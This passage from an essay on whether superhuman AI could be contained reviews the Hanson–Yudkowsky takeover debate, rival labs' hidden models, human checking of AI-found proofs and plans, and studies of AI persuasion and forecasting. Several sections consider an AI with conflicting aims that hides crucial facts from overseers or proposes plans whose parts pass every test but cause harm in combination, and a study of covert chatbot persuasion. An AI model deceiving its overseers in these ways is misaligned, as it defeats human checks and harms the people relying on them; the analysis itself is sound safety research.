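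Hanson answered that the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to exterminate people without damaging those institutions. In a later post that *Our Future* also reprints, he argued that if the law protects software from theft by other software, it may protect people too. He accepted that people who can't keep up with a faster world face greater risks unless they have fast allies.

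Yudkowsky claims that the AIs would easily agree to exclude people, and also that AIs of different designs would find it hard to share knowledge. Both claims can be true, since countries can sign a treaty without understanding each other's science, but the second casts some doubt on the first. He needed a reason to think that this particular agreement would be easy to make and enforce.

History also gives Hanson's argument only partial support. For decades the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, gained influence from the rivalry between France and Britain in North America, and they lost much of it after France gave up Canada in 1763. Well-developed property law in Britain and later the United States did not stop settlers from taking most Haudenosaunee land. Rivalry helped the Haudenosaunee while the stronger powers wanted them as allies, and the law helped them only as far as those powers chose to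 apply it.

The Haudenosaunee could at least understand what both empires were doing. If AIs are uncontainable, people might have to rely on protectors whose reasoning they can't follow. Rivals could still be useful, just as a patient who knows no medicine can ask for a second opinion. If an AI had a plan that no human would think of, and each of five rivals had a 50 percent chance of spotting it, the chance that all five missed it would be about 3 percent. That figure assumes the rivals' blind spots are independent, but systems that learned from much the same text by similar methods probably share many.

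A rival AI that spotted the plan would also need a reason to warn people, and people would need a reason to believe it. They could check the warning once they had heard it if uncontainability held only in its weak form. In the strong form they could not, so a false alarm meant to get a competitor shut down might look just like a true one. They could compare how often each AI's earlier warnings had proved right, but only if they had survived the earlier mistakes.

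### Rival laboratories in 2026

Yudkowsky thought competition would fail before any of this mattered. The first AI to develop nanotechnology, he argued, would take over because it would gain much more that way than by trading. Hanson replied that people can describe any important technology as a fight to the finish, and that such a fight becomes real once a substantial group believes in it. He wanted a specific reason to think AI was different.

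In answer, Yudkowsky described three ways technical progress might work. If it is smooth, nobody pulls far ahead, even when companies keep secrets. If it is steep, a company that doesn't share can pull ahead, but sharing prevents this. If it has cliffs, as he thought progress in AI did, one further discovery can let a project take over, even if everyone had shared everything until the day before.

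Public competition between AI companies has looked smoother than that. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), when only selected users had access. Less than three weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google then released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis ranked third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). This fits Hanson's 2022 observation, in a post in *Our Future*, that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best.

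Public rankings leave out models that companies have not released. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones internal. The gap between the two companies' internal models could be much larger than the gap between their public ones, or just as small.

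These hidden models weaken Hanson's argument that secrecy is expensive, since a company can earn money from one model while it uses a better one in private. But because two rival companies both have hidden models, the Axios report doesn't show that either is far ahead of the other. Hanson and Yudkowsky already disagreed in 2008 about how long a secret lead could last. Hanson suggested that if an AI took two years to grow powerful and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

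The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. If a system's ability doubles every year, a three-week lead makes it about 4 percent more capable than its rivals. If ability doubles every week, the same lead makes it eight times as capable, and if it doubles every day, about two million times. Today's close competition is therefore good evidence that no laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others at the present pace. It is much weaker evidence about a period when AI improves much faster, unless competitors also copy one another faster.

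### Hanson's estimate of a century or more

Hanson also expected AI to arrive much later than now seems likely. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had earlier calculated a similar figure from AI researchers' own estimates of how far their work had progressed. He argued that if a field has taken many decades to get halfway, it is unlikely to finish in the next five years.

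The estimate of a century would be very hard to defend today. Just over seven years after the interview, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and METR had already found that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. The estimate is not strictly refuted, because machines still can't do everything that people can.

Hanson's mistake about timing does not refute his argument about concentration. AI could come early and still be spread across several competing companies, and so far this is roughly what has happened. He supported both conclusions with the idea that innovation comes in many small steps, but small steps can add up quickly if enough people and computing power are devoted to them.

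The mistake does undermine his advice about when to prepare. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, and recommended saving most of the resources until people knew more about the systems they would need to control. He agreed that the case for starting early would be stronger if AI might appear all at once. If it did, and the average wait were two centuries, it would have about a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year. But early work can be worthwhile even if AI doesn't arrive suddenly. If several powerful AIs are likely to appear within a few years, people have only those years to work out which laws will bind the AIs and who will enforce them.

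## Whether people can recognise and understand solutions found by AI

Anyone who enforces laws on powerful AIs will sometimes have to judge a plan that no human thought of. They might be able to predict that it will work, check that it works, or understand afterwards why it worked. People often have one of these abilities without the others. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain about seventy years before John Vane explained how in 1971. An engineer may understand why a bridge collapsed without having predicted that it would.

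Strong uncontainability concerns only the first ability, since Yudkowsky's medieval observer might manage the other two once the air conditioner was running. Arbital leaves open whether a superintelligence might also have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. It doesn't count the trivial kind of explanation in which a person with enough paper follows rules that imitate a mind that does understand.

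Most of the evidence so far is about whether people can check and understand AI solutions, so it bears less directly on the strong form of cognitive uncontainability than it may seem.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand any explanation. He starts from the fact that a fairly simple computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He thinks something similar is true of explanation. Small changes sometimes give a system unlimited reach. For example, when people switched from tallies to digits whose value depends on their position, they could easily write any number. Deutsch believes that human thought made a similar jump, and that people are now "universal explainers" who can understand anything that any mind can.

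He reasons that an explanation could still be beyond us only if we lacked either speed and memory or some special quality of mind. Computers and paper can supply the speed and memory. He sees no reason to believe the special quality exists, and he compares a world that only superhuman minds could explain to a world run by gods. This is another version of the charge of magical thinking, applied to the possibility that Arbital left open.

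The weak step in Deutsch's argument is from computation to explanation. Every laptop is a universal computer, but it doesn't follow that a laptop can understand anything. Explaining must therefore require some ability beyond computation, and Deutsch needs to show that this ability has no limits of its own. A few jumps in the history of numbers and writing suggest this but don't establish it.

Limits of time and memory may also matter in practice, even if Deutsch is right in principle. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof once. Deutsch could answer that a good explanation is much shorter than a list of steps, and that people can look for one. They often find one, but perhaps not before somebody has to make a decision. For example, an explanation found years later doesn't help a guard who has an hour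 to approve a plan.

Deutsch's view is also more compatible with uncontainability than it sounds. If people are universal explainers, then eleventh-century builders were too, yet they had no reason to expect an air conditioner to cool the air. Deutsch agrees with Popper that nobody can foresee the content of knowledge that doesn't exist yet, and he calls attempts to do so "prophecy". This supports Yudkowsky's view that an agent which makes discoveries will surprise us, but it also counts against detailed predictions of what those discoveries would let the agent do.

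### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether top players could learn ideas from the program that human games do not contain.

Schut and colleagues first had to find such ideas inside AlphaZero. For each chess position, its network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, to apply to those numbers. They then compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one, and required the weighted total *v* · *z* to be at least as high at every step of the better line as at the same step of the worse one. Of the lists that met this condition, they chose one with the smallest total size of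 weights, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

The method produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not yet know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns from grandmasters' games could describe those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

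Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

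The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, and no grandmaster studied unrelated puzzles for comparison. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the study period may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves.

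In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square but missed a better way to get it there. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, so that Black would push a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so in one continuation White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing these lines, the grandmaster could explain why the move was clever.

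The first round of puzzles tested whether players could find a move. Their comments and the last round tested whether they understood the move well enough to use its idea elsewhere. Nobody asked the players to rate AlphaZero's moves before seeing the analysis, so the study didn't directly measure what they would have expected. The closest evidence is in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which reports that in the last round grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

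The players failed to recognise a good plan, but this is not the strong form of uncontainability, because they knew all the rules. The results also show little about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues chose the concepts that looked easiest to teach.

### An algorithm made from old parts

In theoretical computer science, experts had better reason to expect an approach to fail. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*², and for decades nobody had lowered the exponent. Methods for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network had similarly been stuck at *n*³. Researchers came to assume that both exponents were the best possible, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

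*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed the algorithm instead, without further human input. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM algorithm saves only about 1 percent, ignoring constant factors, so the result matters mainly for theory.

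The algorithm computes selected entries of the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. It adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published the year before. It skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries, which doesn't work well with most known multiplication methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Theorists had already proved that a fast solution to a closely related problem would give fast solutions to 3SUM and shortest paths. They had taken this as a sign that the related problem was hard, but combining the same proofs with Claude's discovery gave faster algorithms for both.

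If someone had told the two researchers a year earlier to try Schönhage's identity, they might well have thought it unlikely to work. But they weren't missing any facts, since the main ingredients were more than forty years old. Once they had the full algorithm, they could check it using what they already knew, so this case is an example of the weak form of uncontainability.

The case is more informative about whether people can understand a solution after an AI has found it, and here they could. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and by early October they had simplified and strengthened it and found a new use for it. A follow-up paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), appeared the same month. Claude's session had produced 16 million tokens, or about 12 million words, which would take someone a hundred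 eight-hour days to read, but the researchers needed only the final algorithm. They were specialists in exactly this area and used Claude to help check details, so the case shows only what experts can understand with an AI's help.

### Checking without understanding

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper before Anthropic used an internal model to verify its main results in Lean. For OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, verification came first. OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October 2026, and a version that a computer could check existed the next day. A week later, OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

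A proof checker can work quickly because it only has to confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. This takes no insight, and a computer can do it for a proof of any length. Translating an ordinary proof into this form used to be slow work for specialists. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to do the translation is changing mathematics.

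The checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. In early October OpenAI released a large set of results, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems and found that 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Comparing the statements is usually much less work than following the proofs, but it requires understanding the problem.

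Long before modern AI, mathematicians found that people can check a solution without understanding it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through more than a thousand cases. Many mathematicians complained that the proof did not show why the theorem was true.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warn in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the results. For the 2027 conference, they limited each author to five submissions, made the papers public under their authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. According to the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The call for papers also requires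 all listed authors to be human.

In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects the videos to serve as a check that at least one author understands each paper. He notes that an author could read out a script written by AI, though he thinks reviewers would probably notice. STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. At 25 minutes per paper, reviewers would have nearly 700 hours of video to watch.

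The rules are evidence that specialists consider the problem serious, but they don't measure how common it is. Reviewers could use the videos to help measure this by recording how often an author fails to explain a correct proof. Even then, a bad talk would show only that this author had not understood the proof, perhaps for lack of trying, and not that nobody could. The quick work on 3SUM gives some reason to hope that people can understand such proofs.

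### When the experts' answer was wrong

Physicists usually have no proof checker for a calculation, so they compare the answer with one worked out by an expert. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had web access and could write and run programs, got 49 of the final answers right.

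At first the researchers thought Astra had done worse, because they had marked several more of its answers as wrong. When they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers matched theirs in every case.

This tested whether people can check an AI's solutions. The experts' reference answers led to the wrong verdict, though the experts could find their mistakes once the disagreement prompted them to look. The test provides little evidence for or against the strong form, because the problems called for known techniques and nobody asked the experts to judge Astra's methods in advance.

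The episode does show how an expert's answer becomes a less reliable standard for judging AI as AI improves. Suppose that experts get 5 percent of such problems wrong, an AI gets 2 percent wrong, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, only the expert will be wrong about 70 percent of the time. If they make the same mistake, which is more likely when both rely on the same published paper, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

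Mistakes may also become harder to notice as models improve. Chandra and colleagues found that weaker models made some errors that would have been obvious to an expert, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which got 46 answers right, made subtler errors. In one problem, it used starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the data specified in the question. A reader who did not already have the right answer might easily have missed that.

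### Plans that no computer can check

Proofs are relatively easy to check because mathematicians have written down all the rules that a proof may use. A plan to cure a disease or reduce crime in a city depends on how cells or people behave, and nobody has a complete list of rules for that. A computer could confirm that the crime plan succeeds in a simulated city, but not that the simulation includes everything important.

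For most plans, the final check is to try them. This works well when failure does little harm and shows up quickly, as when a computer program crashes on a test machine, but badly when the harm is permanent or appears late. Doctors who prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness in the late 1950s could see that it brought relief, but this checked only the intended effect. They learned later that the drug caused severe birth defects.

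People can sometimes test parts of a plan before risking the whole. An eleventh-century builder who doubted the air conditioner could have tested one fact behind it, that compressing air heats it, by using a tight plunger in a wooden tube. Air compressed fast enough gets hot enough to light tinder. That result would have given the builder some reason to take the rest of the design more seriously. The strong form of uncontainability depends on facts the observer lacks, so each fact people can test makes an agent a little easier to contain.

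This approach works best with an AI that is trying to be understood. AlphaZero had no reason to hide its plans from the researchers who studied it. An AI whose aims conflicted with ours might explain its plan truthfully but leave out the crucial fact. It might also propose a plan whose parts pass every test individually and cause harm only when combined.

People could protect themselves from some of this by refusing every plan that they can't test piece by piece, but they would lose good plans too. A medieval town with that rule and no way to compress air would have rejected a working air conditioner along with the frauds. How many good plans they would lose depends on how often the best available plan is one that experts would dismiss, which the test with unlabelled plans described earlier could measure.

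## Tests in persuasion and in forecasting world events

Researchers can measure how far a speech moves opinion, even though nobody can prove in advance that it will win votes, and anyone can check a forecast once the event has happened. Persuasion and forecasting both bear on cognitive uncontainability because an AI that persuaded people could use whatever those people control, and an AI could prepare for situations people did not expect if it foresaw events better than they did.

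Defenders and critics have also disagreed about these skills. *Rich domain* ranks its examples from simple to rich, and puts the human brain after a real-world game of tic-tac-toe and just before the Internet. Arbital's *Real is rich* lists tactics for real-world chess, including psychological ones such as choosing a move especially likely to fool a particular opponent.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They think most of the error in both tasks is "irreducible",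 because it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the lowest error possible.

Because of the condition about self-interest, Narayanan and Kapoor object to persuasion tests in which people give up nothing, or only donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. They were also unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

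### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In three of their four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

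The researchers tried hard to find strong human opponents. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

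| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | – | about 13 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

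In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

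These experiments refute the view that trained people were close to the limit of persuasion, at least in typed conversations between strangers. They don't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and few would say that giving some pennies to a children's charity was against their interests. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not paste in prepared answers, a simple tool of the sort Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says their predictions about persuasion and forecasting are already false or soon will be. The prediction about persuasion may soon prove false, but to test it, researchers would have to ask people for something they had good reason to refuse.

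### Where the AI's advantage came from

Debaters took a minute and a half to type a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, and participants mostly couldn't tell who was giving them false claims. Both results suggest that the claims made the AI persuasive, but slowing the AI does not prove this because it changed several things at once.

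Narayanan and Kapoor argued that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in only a few tasks, such as chess. Persuasion by text now seems to be another such task.

The researchers had told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, a familiar method that debaters also use. The debaters who returned for coaching could read the AI's instructions, argue with it, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. They understood the AI's method but could not use it as well, probably because they could not write fast enough. The AI was therefore a formidable opponent, but not an uncontainable one, even in the weak form.

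However, this experiment was unlikely to reveal an unfamiliar strategy, because the researchers had chosen the strategy themselves. They also don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. An AI that learned which explanation was right could use it in ways that debaters have not tried.

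Earlier work gives little reason to think that size alone leads models to better methods of persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), some of the same researchers tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. The researchers judged both more important than further increases in size. In another of their experiments, which used single written messages, increases in size brought sharply diminishing returns, and the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on the subject.

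### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Participants in these experiments were paid to sit through a discussion, whereas most people never ask a chatbot to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly gave some users a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It brought up the subject only where it fitted the conversation, and at most once per session.

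Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) in an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secret version had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but the share reached only 60 percent.

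Low exposure can't be the only explanation. If the entire effect came from the 60 percent, it would have been about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A few passing remarks seem to have much less effect than a proper discussion, as we would expect if the number of claims matters.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, they had the chatbot praise social media to people they had paid to discuss it. That moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

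This is good evidence that a company could not easily change public opinion by slipping arguments into everyday chats, but weaker evidence about an agent that chooses its own methods. Velez and colleagues fixed the topic and the approach, and their software deleted some of the clumsier remarks before users saw them. They also measured the average effect, which matters less to an agent that needs only one person to agree.

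### AI against the best forecasters

The usual human standard in forecasting is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Researchers often compare forecasters by their Brier scores. On a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

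According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025 on a test called ForecastBench, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a specialised system that scored 0.1076 on one set of the test's questions, against 0.1110 for superforecasters. That difference was too small to show which was better, and the system did worse than prediction markets on a harder set. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that chance could easily explain the remaining differences between superforecasters and several AI systems.

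Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts dated from July 2024, so the institute had to use statistical adjustment to compare scores on different questions. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although experiments show that teams do better. Good Judgment added that AI systems might be copying prediction markets, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* points out that the superforecasters' result on market questions is based on only 57 questions. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* observed that if the institute keeps testing new systems, one will eventually beat the old human score by luck.

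The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of these problems. A team of ten of its professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI bots. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, drawn from a pool that included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before 15 March. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, so they could not copy them.

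| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual result about 82 percent as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 99.7 percent as much. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the −0.26 gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

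Metaculus also holds an open contest each season. People took the top two places in spring, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In summer an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Winning one contest takes some luck, but the results persuaded at least one sceptic, the forecaster Robert de Neufville. He had written that language models could not compete with the best people, but a year later he said in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were close. He works with a company that makes such systems.

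Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting therefore holds for now, because AI has only matched a trained team, not meaningfully outperformed it. But most of these questions are easy to score. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI already equals or beats top humans on such questions, and asks whether it can also make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. An agent needs conditional forecasts to plan, since it has to compare what will happen if it acts with what will happen if it doesn't. These forecasts are also harder to check, because only one of the two futures occurs.

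### How much error better reasoning could remove

Whether AI can outperform human forecasters depends on how much of the remaining error is irreducible. Suppose the available evidence gives an event a probability of *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. The expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from chance, and nobody with the same evidence can reduce it. Better reasoning can reduce only the second, which comes from the forecaster's mistake. If the right probability is 80 percent and the forecaster says 70, the expected score is 0.16 + 0.01, so correcting the ten-point mistake would improve it by only about 6 percent.

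A forecaster's score doesn't show how much of it is due to chance. A flawless forecaster would score about 0.11 if every event had an 87 percent chance of going one way, and so would someone who was off by 33 percentage points on every question when the evidence already settled the answer. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) shows that when the evidence contains little information about an outcome, even the best possible method can do only slightly better than a forecast made without it. The result is theoretical, and someone would still have to estimate the limit for elections or wars.

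There is some evidence that reasoning improves forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* compares eight pairs of bots. Both bots in each pair used the same model, but one was set to reason more before answering, and it did better in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, the extra reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3, which corresponds to giving the actual result about 7 percent more probability. These bots were weaker than the professionals, so the comparison shows that reasoning can help a forecaster catch up with them, but not whether it can take a forecaster well beyond their level.

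Some forecasting error can also disappear without any new facts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) divides a model's improvement after training into less bias, less random noise and better use of relevant information. The balance depended on the reward used in training. One reward mainly improved the model's use of information, while another did most to reduce bias.

Metaculus could use its data to find a minimum for the removable error. If two forecasters have the same evidence and disagree, at least one of them is not at the limit. Averaging their forecasts improves the Brier score, compared with the mean of their separate scores, by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If the professionals and the bots typically differed by 20 percentage points, averaging would improve the score by 0.01, or about 9 percent of a score of 0.11. If they rarely differed,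 it would be more plausible that both were at the limit, though they might also be making the same mistakes.

If the bots' score stays near zero in later seasons while the models behind them improve, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor, but a score of +20 would refute them. Even if there is a real limit on how well people can forecast from the news, it might not apply to an AI that could read a government's private messages.

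### Whether the forecasting methods were new

The bots mostly forecast as people do. Metaculus instructs its own bots, in about 30 lines, to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. It also tells them to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. Cassi AI's system, the best on ForecastBench in July, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A team of people could do all of this, but would take much longer and cost far more.

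A model's written reasons may omit some of what affected its answer, so a familiar explanation could hide unfamiliar reasoning. But the scores provide no evidence of this, because the bots have only scored as well as people who use much the same methods.

Forecasting could still test something close to the strong form. Metaculus could select questions on which the bots and the professionals strongly disagreed, show the professionals the bots' reasons, and let them forecast again. If the professionals usually changed their minds when the bots were right, they would be recognising good reasoning they had missed. If they read the reasons, kept their original forecasts and were usually wrong, the bots would probably be using something about the world that experts could not recognise even after reading about it.
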